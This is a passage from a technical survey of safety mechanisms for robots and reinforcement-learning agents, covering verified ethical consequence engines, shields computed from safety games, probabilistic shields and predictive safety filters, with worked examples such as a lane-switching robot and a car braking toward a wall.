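These theorems cover how the engine chooses an action given its predictions, but not whether the predictions are true. Suppose a human is walking toward a second hole that isn't on the engine's map. The simulator predicts that the human will be safe under all four actions, so every human score is 0, the filter removes no actions on the human's account, and the robot carries on to its goal while the human falls in. The theorem still holds, because the engine never selected an action that it *predicted* would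 put the human in a hole. Checking the engine for longer wouldn't help, because the checker already covered the case where the human is predicted to be safe under every action, and the engine handled it correctly.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a recent paper on lunar rovers, measures this gap. It proves a safety theorem that assumes sound observations, then tests how far that assumption can fail before the conclusion no longer holds. Its system can also leave a fact undecided after an inconclusive reading, and must then sense again before it acts. The engine that Dennis and colleagues checked has no undecided state, since an outcome is either on the list of predictions or not.

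The program the researchers checked also differed from the one that drove the e-puck. The checker required Java, so they rewrote the engine from Python, and they replaced the robot's potential functions with the precedence filter. The checking could therefore have missed a bug in the original Python code.

### What the filter cannot express

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine predicts only one action ahead, so it can't detect when an acceptable action will leave it with only unacceptable ones. The move to the far corner is an example.

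The strict order also can't represent the view that humans generally matter more than robots but that a robot may come a little too close to someone to avoid being wrecked. It ignores context too, so an outcome is equally bad in all circumstances. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be too simple for a robot in someone's home, where the duty to report a problem can conflict with privacy. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* adds that simulation is a poor way to predict some harms, such as threats to a person's free will.

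Finally, somebody outside the engine has to supply its priorities. A model checker can confirm that the engine follows them, but they may still be bad. Dennis's talk includes the example of a smart home that won't evacuate people from a fire. Its designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "people leave the house" a value of −1, since a home shouldn't normally drive its occupants out. They also adopted the principle of double effect, which allows an action only if it does more good than harm and none of the harm is intended. In daylight, an evacuation scores 10 − 1 = 9, so it does more good than harm. But people get to safety by leaving the house, so the harm counts as intended and the home rules out the evacuation.

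In this case the predictions are right and the software follows its rules. Dennis recommends separate sanity checks for such problems, such as checking that safety concerns override everything else. A model checker can run these too, if someone thinks to specify them.

### A later ethical layer

Four years after the grid study, the Bristol and Liverpool groups built a robot whose decision-making code they could check more directly. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that an ethical layer should have all three of these properties.

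To be proactive, a consequence engine has to generate actions of its own. The e-puck's controller had included every square of a grid as an option, which isn't practical in most places. In the new design, the controller produces only tasks that serve its goal, and a simulator predicts their results. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, which send the robot to points on the human's predicted path, starting with the earliest one it can reach in time.

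For transparency, a recorder logs the positions, the options, their scores and the rule used to choose between them. To make the layer verifiable, the team wrote its decision module as explicit rules over stored beliefs, using a Python library they had built for the purpose. Software translates those rules into a model for the checker. The team took this approach because they had learned from the grid study how hard it is to extract an accurate model from ordinary Python code.

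The rules are Asimov's three laws, which Bremner and colleagues chose as a familiar test case but don't recommend. The module compares two tasks by how close the human gets to danger, then by how well the robot obeys an order, then by the danger to the robot. It moves to the next law only if the tasks tie on the one before. Thresholds determine what counts as a tie. In most of the trials, two tasks tied on the first law if both kept the human more than 1.5 metres from danger, so the robot didn't abandon its job to widen a margin that was already big enough. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that setting these thresholds is an ethical decision.

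The layer was tested on two NAO humanoid robots, one standing in for a human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Test | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Robot's own goal is A | Went to B |
| Obedience | Human orders robot to A | Went to A |
| Save human | Human walks toward A, robot's goal is B | Stopped the human, then went to B |
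| Save human and obey | Human walks toward A after ordering robot there | Stopped the human, then went to A |
| Save human, with an extra rule | As in "save human", but robot prefers to arrive early | Met the human on the path, closer to A |

The extra rule made the robot's timing less critical. Without it, errors in the predicted walking times made the robot approach the human from the side. Bremner and colleagues describe one trial of each test, which they say is representative of several, and give no success rates. The proxy human also walked at only 2 centimetres per second, half the robot's speed. The trials demonstrate that the rules work in the intended order, but they provide little evidence of reliability.

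The proofs are stronger evidence, but the time they required grew sharply with the number of tasks. The checker confirmed each of the three laws in under a minute when there were two tasks to choose from, after exploring 1,192 states. The team gave up on the three-task version after a week.

The team also tried to prove that the module always chooses a task, but the checker quickly found a counterexample. The checker had been supplying every possible set of comparisons, including circular ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. No task is best in that case, so the module chooses none. The team then assumed that circles don't occur, which is reasonable for comparisons based on distances. With that assumption, the proofs for three tasks succeeded, but checking each law took between 64 and 77 hours and covered 1,708,076 states. That was more than 1,400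 times as many states as with two tasks, even though the assumption reduced the number.

The module adds the planner's three tasks to those it already has, and in the "save human" trial it compared five. Bremner and colleagues consider checking three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. The result very likely extends to five, since each law works by comparing two tasks at a time and the comparisons can't form a cycle, but the model checker didn't confirm this.

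Bremner and colleagues call the result the first formally verified ethical robot, though a footnote limits the claim to a simple laboratory scenario. They verified the decision module but not the planner or the simulator. If the planner offers no point from which the robot can save the human, the module correctly picks the least bad option, but the robot still fails to save the human. The simulator assumes that a person doesn't know which objects are dangerous and walks in a straight line to the nearest object in that direction. The team had also labelled the dangerous object in advance. They accept that because the world is unpredictable, nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

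Getting those inputs right may be the harder job. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that recognising a risk to someone is difficult even in a controlled laboratory, and that the risk depends on who the person is and who else is there. A frail person is in more danger from the same fall, and a nurse standing nearby may change what the robot ought to do.

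## Shields in reinforcement learning

Dennis and colleagues wrote their engine first and then proved that it followed its rules. In shielding, an engineer writes the safety rule first, and software then computes a filter that enforces it as long as the model is correct.

A reinforcement learning program, or agent, learns by trial and error, so at first it can only discover that an action is dangerous by taking it. This is a problem when a single mistake can do serious damage, such as a fall from a cliff.

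*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield enforces only the safety rule, and the agent learns everything else. In a self-driving car, for example, the shield would make the car obey red lights and speed limits, while the agent learned to drive smoothly and the way its passenger likes.

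### A rule, a model and a game

The main example in "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or not. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

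Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so one part of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it has to stay closed for the two steps after that.

The shield also needs an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. The tank's abstraction records the water level in whole litres and which levels can follow each one. It leaves out energy use because the rule doesn't involve it. An abstraction can be crude, but it has to include everything the real environment might do.

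Software then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between two players. The system picks the actions, and the environment picks any response that the abstraction permits. The system wins if the game never reaches a state that breaks the rule. For the tank, the valve rule has six states and the water has 100 levels, which makes 600 combinations. Adding one state for a broken rule and one for tank behavior that the abstraction does not permit gives the 602 states that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

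The winning region is a safe set like the care robot's. It contains every state from which the system can keep the rule forever, whatever the modelled environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the system in this region. It therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

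If the tank does something the abstraction rules out, that counts as a win for the system. A tank with a leak that the abstraction didn't include can therefore run dry without contradicting the proof. Alshiekh and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can keep a machine out of any state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that its vision system has classified an object correctly.

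### Computing the winning region

The computation starts with every state that doesn't violate the rule. It removes each state that has no action for which every possible response stays inside the set. Then it repeats this with the smaller set, because one removal can leave another state without a good action. It stops when a round removes nothing:

W₀ = all states that do not violate the rule

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have some action whose possible next states are all in Wᵢ

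Mathematicians call the final set a fixed point because applying the step again doesn't change it. The process always ends because the number of states is finite, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the game.

Suppose a robot is rolling down a sloping floor with two lanes of five cells each. At every step it moves one column to the right, either staying in its lane or switching to the other. It can't stop or go back.

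| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lane | U1 | U2 (wet) | U3 | U4 | U5 (hole) |
| Lower lane | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 (dock) |

From column 3 onward, a wall separates the lanes, so a dead end starts at U3. The floor at U2 is wet, and a robot that tries to switch lanes there may slide into U3 instead. A robot that reaches the dock can stay there permanently.

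The starting set contains every cell except U5.

- Round 1 removes U4, because its only action leads into the hole.
- Round 2 removes U3, because it leads only to U4.
- Round 3 removes U2, because keeping the lane leads to U3 and switching might.
- Round 4 removes nothing. At U1 the robot can still switch to L2.

The winning region is U1 and the whole lower lane, so the shield blocks "keep lane" at U1 and "switch" at L1 and L2.

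A check that simulates one step would let the robot keep its lane at U1, since U2 is only a wet patch. Looking further ahead does not help if the simulator plays out a single future in which the steering works normally. It then finds a route from U2 through L3 to the dock, so the check allows the move at any horizon. The winning region excludes U2 because one of the possible responses leads into the dead end.

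### Before or after the choice

The longer 2017 version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. At U1, the list would contain only "switch". A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the agent chose "keep lane" at U1, the shield would replace it with "switch".

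With a pre-shield, the agent still chooses among the safe actions, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, and not all do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions).

When a post-shield replaces an agent's action, the training algorithm has to decide which action to credit with the result. Suppose the agent proposes "keep lane", the shield substitutes "switch", and the robot earns a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing "keep lane" or giving it the reward that "switch" earned. The second option can teach the agent to favor driving toward the hole, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing that action. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training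 in both cases.

They also suggest letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe one and chooses one itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. This follows the agent's preferences more closely and lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

### Minimal interference and convergence

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, since a shield could be safe simply by blocking nearly everything. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action brings some chance of a violation no matter what the agent does afterward. A shield based only on the abstraction therefore couldn't allow the action and still guarantee safety.

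Whether a shield interferes "as little as possible" therefore depends on the abstraction. If somebody mops up the water at U2 without updating the model, the shield falsely refuses "keep lane" at U1 but still counts as minimally interfering.

The other guarantee is about learning. Some algorithms provably converge on the best policy in any Markov decision process, a standard model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an environment and its shield together form another Markov decision process, so the same proofs apply. This requires three things:

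- The shield must not change over time.
- The agent must be able to observe whatever the shield remembers, such as how long ago the valve last moved.
- If every action on the agent's list is unsafe, the replacement must come from a fixed probability distribution.

The agent then converges on the best policy available under the shield, which may earn less reward than the best policy without one. The argument applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence proof without the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that shields which only reject actions don't come with convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. It proposes a shield that uses noisy sensor readings to turn the agent's policy into a safer one, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe.

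### The first experiments

The two versions of the paper report these simulated tests:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents earned negative rewards, and the shielded one tended to learn faster |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | 0.6 seconds | Only the agent that ranked three actions, without punishment, found the best route |
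| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | Shielded car never crashed, while the other was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | Both found the best policy, the shielded agent much sooner |
| Pac-Man-like maze with one ghost | Under 7 seconds | Shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

The 2017 version also includes Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that collects divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same.

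The agent in Seaquest learned from the pixels on the screen, but the shield read the game's internal state directly, an advantage similar to that of motion capture in Winfield's laboratory. The grid-world shields also had exact models of their grids. A shield with a perfect model and perfect perception ought to prevent every crash, so the more informative result is that shielding often made learning faster, because the agent wasted less time on disasters.

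### Replacing "never" with a risk threshold

A safety game treats likely and unlikely responses the same. If switching lanes could fail in any cell, even once in a million attempts, round 4 would remove U1 as well. For many real machines, a rule that allows no risk would leave very few actions or none.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replaced the worst case with probabilities. The newest software for such shields, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe, computes the risk of an action *a* in a state *s* as

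risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from *s*′),

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s*′. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

Suppose switching lanes on the wet floor at U2 fails 5% of the time. The lowest achievable risk at U2 is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Keeping the lane at U1 always leads to U2, so it also has a risk of 0.05. A shield with a 5% threshold lets the robot keep its lane at U1, and one with a 1% threshold doesn't.

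Accepting some risk can improve learning. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid where wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that used risk thresholds of 3% and 5% over the next 20 steps than with a zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield made it fly around a building, while the other two let it pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls.

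Jansen and colleagues originally used a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, so with δ = 0.5 an action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This always leaves at least one action available. But if the safest action has no risk, as at U1, the shield blocks every action that has any risk.

They tested it on Pac-Man with more ghosts, after learning a model of the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes. These are the win rates during 300 training episodes:

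| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield predicted only ten steps ahead, which can be too few when three or four ghosts gradually surround Pac-Man. It still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340. Extending the horizon is difficult because the largest shield already took about six hours to compute on a single processor core, and errors in the ghost model build up with every extra step. Without a limit on the horizon, the probability of a violation is often one, because anything that can happen at each step will eventually happen.

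### Small risks add up

The risk formula uses the *lowest achievable* probability of a violation, so it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, which the agent doesn't have to do. At the next step, the shield applies the same threshold again without counting the risk already taken. An agent that takes a 5% risk at each of ten steps has about a 40% chance of a violation (1 − 0.95¹⁰), although each action passed a 5% threshold.

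Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still prefer the design. They note that the alternative methods, which count past risks against the agent even if nothing went wrong, tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that there is no perfect solution. Their proof is roughly as follows. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and one that destroys the robot, and the rule allows at most a 50% chance of destruction. An agent that would take the bad exit in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, obeys the rule, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to be destroyed.

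The shield observes the robot in only one of the rooms, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the bad exit in both rooms, it fails to enforce the risk limit, but if it blocks the bad exit in either room, it interferes with an agent that was obeying the limit. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can be both safe and minimally interfering. With a limit of zero, the original shield is both.

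Heck and colleagues choose to keep the safety guarantee and accept some unnecessary blocking. Their shields start out strict and then permit more of the agent's choices, one at a time, after checking that the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. In one simulation, a delivery drone with no shield crashed 24% of the time, and the limit was 20%:

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
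|---|---|---|
| Original, zero risk | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold at each step | 24% | 100% |
| New, built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| New, built from earlier logs | 20% | 66% |

In this case the threshold shield made no practical difference. The new shields usually need a record of the agent's history to be this permissive, and they require complete knowledge of the model, including its probabilities.

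An engineer can also loosen a shield during operation. Jansen and colleagues lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterward. This may get a stalled robot moving, but the convergence proof no longer applies because it requires a fixed shield. It also lets the robot take more risks when its task is going badly, which may not be the right time to allow them.

### Larger, continuous and partly hidden environments

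Each object the shield tracks multiplies the number of states. The main remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², mostly by ignoring which dots Pac-Man had eaten. They then computed the shield in pieces, ignoring ghosts too far away to matter.

Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The software that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 makes shields much easier to add to ordinary training programs and automatically writes the model for a family of grid worlds. In one of these worlds, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping toward lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept falls rare. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. However,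 the software lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

Hidden information makes the problem much larger. If a robot's exact position is unknown, the shield has to track the set of places where it might be and allow only actions that are safe from all of them. A grid of 64 cells has 2⁶⁴ − 1 such sets, or about 18 billion billion. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the environment into regions and compute a smaller shield for each. A quarter of that grid has 16 cells and only 65,535 sets. Each regional shield must also cover sets that include cells just over the border, so that the robot can cross safely. They report keeping agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. Their method requires a model of which moves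 are possible but not how probable they are, and such a model is much easier to get right.

Continuous quantities such as speed and temperature have infinitely many values. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divides their ranges into finitely many cells and solves a safety game on those cells to produce a shield. It uses simulation to estimate which cells can follow which, because an exact calculation is often too difficult. Simulating a sample of points can miss a rare transition, so the guarantee is weaker than in a game with an exact model. The program then compresses the shield into a decision tree, since neighbouring cells often allow the same actions.

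A shield can also be learned from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a small set of states and actions assumed to keep the system inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, and enlarges it as the agent gathers experience. Long tasks require a very small ε, since even ε = 0.001 guarantees only a 37% chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps. Control engineers often avoid computing the whole set by checking for a backup plan at each step, as predictive safety filters do.

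### How a shield differs from a consequence engine

Winfield's engine simulated one future for each action, in which the proxy human kept walking in a straight line. A safety game covers every response in its model, so a shield for the same arena would have to allow for the proxy human turning, stopping or speeding up. This makes the guarantee much stronger and the robot more cautious. The shield needs its model in advance, whereas the engine rebuilt its simulated scene from new measurements every half-second.

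The original shield only blocks actions, even in an emergency, whereas the consequence engine switches to ranking them when a human is in danger.

The engine's rule also includes a duty to rescue, which most shields lack. A shield with the rule "the robot never falls into the hole" will let the robot drive past someone who is about to fall in. If the rule were "no human ever falls into the hole", the shield would block any action that left a human beyond the robot's reach. When someone was near the hole, it might allow only the action that intercepts them. However, the shield would require a rescue only when it could guarantee success.

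Duties without a deadline are harder for a shield to enforce. No finite delay violates the rule "the robot eventually delivers the tea", because the robot might still deliver it later. A shield can block actions that make delivery impossible, such as draining the battery. But Koenighofer and colleagues explain that it is hard to decide when a shield should force the agent to make progress on such a task, because the agent might have been about to do so anyway.

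### When no safe action remains

Sometimes the computation removes the starting state, so no shield can guarantee the rule from there. This would happen with the rule "no human ever falls" in Winfield's two-human trials if both humans walked steadily toward the hole and the robot could reach only one in time. Every action would then lead to a violation, so the rule would not favor saving one person over saving nobody. Despite dithering, the consequence engine saved at least one proxy human more often than not.

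An engineer at least learns this before the robot moves. Koenighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement if possible, for example by accepting a small risk or changing the rule to "at least one human is saved".

A machine can also end up outside the winning region because something happens that the model left out. The shield then needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk, much as Winfield's engine does. If a gust of wind blew the robot from the lower lane into U2, no action there would meet a shield's 1% risk threshold. The shield would then make the robot try to switch lanes, with a 5% chance of ending up in the hole.

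## Predictive safety filters

The first shields had to compute the whole winning region before the machine started, which is practical when the model has 602 states. A small drone's state takes twelve numbers, each of which varies continuously, so nobody can list the states. A predictive safety filter instead searches at each step for a single plan that starts from the machine's current state with the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. If it finds one, the action goes ahead.

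Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed the filter so that any learning program could control a machine without having to account for the machine's limits. They adapted it from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Such a controller normally plans how to do its task, whereas the filter plans only how to bring the machine to safety. The machine rarely follows one of the filter's plans to the end.

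### The optimisation problem

At each time step *k*, the filter chooses a sequence of inputs u₀, u₁, …, u<sub>N−1</sub> that minimises

‖u<sub>prop</sub> − u₀‖

subject to five conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₀ = x(k) | The plan starts from the machine's measured state, x(k) |
| x<sub>i+1</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>) | Each later state follows from the world model, f |
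| x<sub>i</sub> ∈ X | Every state on the way is in X, the set of allowed states |
| u<sub>i</sub> ∈ U | Every input is in U, the set of inputs the machine can produce |
| x<sub>N</sub> ∈ S | After N steps, the machine is in the terminal set, S |

Here u<sub>prop</sub> is the proposer's input, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, and N is the horizon in steps. The double bars denote the distance between two inputs. If the smallest possible distance is zero, the machine carries out the proposed input unchanged. Otherwise it carries out u₀, the nearest input after which it can still stay safe.

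Only the first input counts toward the distance. The rest of the plan doesn't have to perform well, and for a car it is often just "brake as hard as possible".

The terminal set S has to be a safe set, but it can be small and easy to find. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that standing still is the simplest choice when nothing else moves. Planning extends this set, because any state from which the machine can reach S within N steps is also safe. A longer horizon therefore lets the filter approve more actions.

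### Why there is always a next plan

If a predictive safety filter can find a safe plan now, it can also find one a moment later, and the proof is short. Without this guarantee, the filter would be of little use.

Suppose that at the previous step the filter found the plan u₀, u₁, …, u<sub>N−1</sub>, which ends at a state x<sub>N</sub> in S. The machine carried out u₀. If the model is right, the machine is now exactly where the plan said it would be, and the remaining inputs u₁, …, u<sub>N−1</sub> still lead to x<sub>N</sub>. That plan is one input too short. But S is a safe set, so some input ū keeps the machine inside S from x<sub>N</sub>. The sequence

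u₁, u₂, …, u<sub>N−1</sub>, ū

therefore meets all five conditions. It may not be the plan closest to the new proposal, but it shows that the problem has a solution. The same argument works at every later step.

Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. If a car's last plan was "accelerate for one step, then brake to a halt", then after the car accelerates, the rest of that plan, "brake to a halt", is the fallback for the new step, and ū is "stay stopped".

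The fallback also takes very little time to compute. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests in which shifting an old plan along by one step took about 0.1 milliseconds, while computing a new plan took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version of the filter for linear systems that uses this fallback whenever the optimisation has no solution. The filter follows the stored plan one input at a time. When the plan runs out, the machine is inside the terminal set, where a simple controller takes over and keeps it safe.

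### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second toward a wall 12 metres away. In the filter's model, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the horizon is 25 steps, and the terminal set is "standing still, not past the wall". The car needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed *v*, so at the start it needs 10 metres and has 2 to spare.

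The driver proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After one step the car would be doing 10.2 metres per second and would have 10.99 metres left. It would need 10.40 metres to stop, so the filter finds a plan and lets the car accelerate.

The driver then proposes the same again. This would leave 9.96 metres at a speed that needs 10.82, so no plan begins with that input. The filter looks for the acceleration *a* closest to 2 that satisfies

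(10.2 + 0.1*a*)² / 10 ≤ 9.97 − 0.005*a*.

The left side is the distance the car would need to stop after the step, and the right side is the distance it would have left. The answer is about −2.1, so the car brakes at about 2.1 metres per second squared.

| Step starts at | Proposed | Applied | Speed after | Distance left | Needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +2 | +2 | 10.20 m/s | 10.99 m | 10.40 m |
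| 0.1 s | +2 | −2.1 | 9.99 m/s | 9.98 m | 9.98 m |
| 0.2 s | +2 | −5 | 9.49 m/s | 9.01 m | 9.01 m |

If the driver keeps asking for more speed, the filter brakes as hard as it can from then on, and the car stops with its bumper against the wall. This result meets the filter's objective, because the filter followed the driver's commands until the last moment when braking could still prevent a crash.

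Too short a horizon makes Winfield's engine miss hazards, but it makes a predictive filter too cautious. Braking from 10 metres per second takes two seconds, so with a horizon of 20 steps the filter would accept only full braking as the first input, even with 2 metres to spare. With 15 steps it would find no plan at all.

### When the brakes are worse than the model

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can really brake at only 4.5 metres per second squared. It needs 11.1 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so at the start it could still have stopped short of the wall.

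The first action the filter approves makes a crash unavoidable. The vehicle is then moving at 10.2 metres per second and needs 11.56 metres to stop, but it has only 10.99.

The car moves as predicted for another 0.2 seconds, because the model is accurate for acceleration and gentle braking. The error appears only after the first step of full braking. At 0.3 seconds the car is going slightly faster than predicted, and the optimisation has no solution. The filter falls back on the old plan, which is to keep braking, and the car hits the wall at about 3.2 metres per second.

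The filter still helped, since without it a driver who accelerated all the way would have hit the wall at about 12 metres per second. But the proof of recursive feasibility gave no protection, because it assumed that the car would be where the model predicted, and a 10% error in one number was enough to make that assumption false. The filter also used up the spare distance that might have absorbed the error, because a filter that intervenes as little as possible lets the machine go up to the limit of what the model predicts is safe.

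### Margins and models fitted to data

One remedy is to assume weaker braking. A filter set to assume 4.5 metres per second squared would have refused the first proposal and braked at about 0.5 metres per second squared instead. On a dry road, that would be a false refusal. A filter set to assume 4 metres per second squared would need 12.5 metres to stop, so it would have no safe plan even at the start and would have had to intervene further from the wall.

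Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear version calculates the margin systematically. Its model adds a disturbance to every step, and the designer has to state limits on the disturbance's size. The filter plans as if there were no disturbance, and a second, simpler controller keeps pulling the real machine back toward the plan. Engineers can then calculate the largest possible gap between the machine and the plan. The machine always stays within that distance of the plan, inside a region called a "tube", so the filter accepts a plan only if the whole tube satisfies the constraints.

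If the car's gap could reach 30 centimetres, the plan would have to stop the car 30 centimetres short of the wall. The corrections also use some braking, so if they could need 0.5 metres per second squared, the plan could use only 4.5 of the available 5.

Such limits are hard to state in advance when engineers know a machine's behaviour only from data. Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter therefore assigns a probability distribution to the unknown quantities in the model, such as tyre grip, and engineers fit that distribution to measurements. The designer chooses how likely the machine must be to satisfy every constraint for the whole run, which is a stricter guarantee than a shield's step-by-step risk threshold.

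The filter also accepts only plans that stay within conditions where the data make the model reliable. If the car had only braked from below 8 metres per second in testing, the filter might reject a plan that relied on braking from 10. The 2018 demonstrations were simulations. In one, a program learned to swing up a pendulum even though the initial data covered only small movements near the bottom.

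Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, replaced the fitted equations with several neural networks. They trained the networks on data from a controller that was safe but not very good at the task. The filter accepts a plan only if every network predicts that it will satisfy the constraints. If the filter finds no such plan, it reuses the previous one. This method led to far fewer violations than other learning methods, but it eliminated them only when the team added a rough model of the system based on prior knowledge. Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong about the same situations, and Gronauer and colleagues admit that their main assumption, that the networks' predictions capture what the real system does, is a very strong one.

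### Recovering after a violation

A gust of wind or a bad starting position can put the machine in a state from which no plan meets all the conditions. In that state, when a safe action matters most, the basic filter cannot find one.

Engineers usually deal with this by softening the constraints with slack variables, which set how far each predicted state may exceed its limit. The filter first computes the smallest slacks that make a plan possible, then finds the input closest to the proposed one that needs no more slack. When the machine is safe, the slacks are all zero and the filter behaves as before.

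Softening the limits guarantees that there is an answer, but the machine might keep breaking a limit slightly forever. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, fix this with two changes. The limits become a little stricter with each step into the future, and a separate function scores how far the last predicted state is from the terminal set. They prove that, with these changes, the total predicted violation shrinks toward zero as long as nothing disturbs the machine.

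Softening suits limits that a machine can cross and come back from, such as a lane marking or a recommended temperature. It is less useful for solid obstacles such as walls. At 0.3 seconds in the wet-road example, a softened filter would plan to stop the car about ten centimetres past the wall's surface, so the car would hit it.

### The miniature racing car

The same research group in Zurich gave the first demonstration on a fast physical machine. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) put the filter on a 1:28 scale radio-controlled car and drove it around a track 80 centimetres wide.

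The filter planned 60 steps ahead, 80 times a second. Each plan therefore covered the next 0.75 seconds and had to be finished within 12.5 milliseconds. The constraint required the two front corners of a box around the car to stay within the track.

For a racing car, Tearle and colleagues used a terminal set of states in which the car was close to the centre line and moving at a steady speed, and a simple controller could keep it there. A terminal set that required the car to stand still would have worked poorly, because every plan would have needed room to stop. They designed the set for 21 curvatures, then searched from 1,000 random starting points for a state from which the car would leave the set, and found none.

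A person first drove the car with a joystick. For part of the lap they drove sensibly, and the filter changed their inputs very little. Then they deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved toward the walls. The filter took over some of the steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the second test, a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert planner. In the first round of training, it kept trying to cut the track's corners, and the filter had to correct it several times a lap. After a few more rounds, the filter made almost no major corrections. The team could train the network on the real car without anyone having to intervene.

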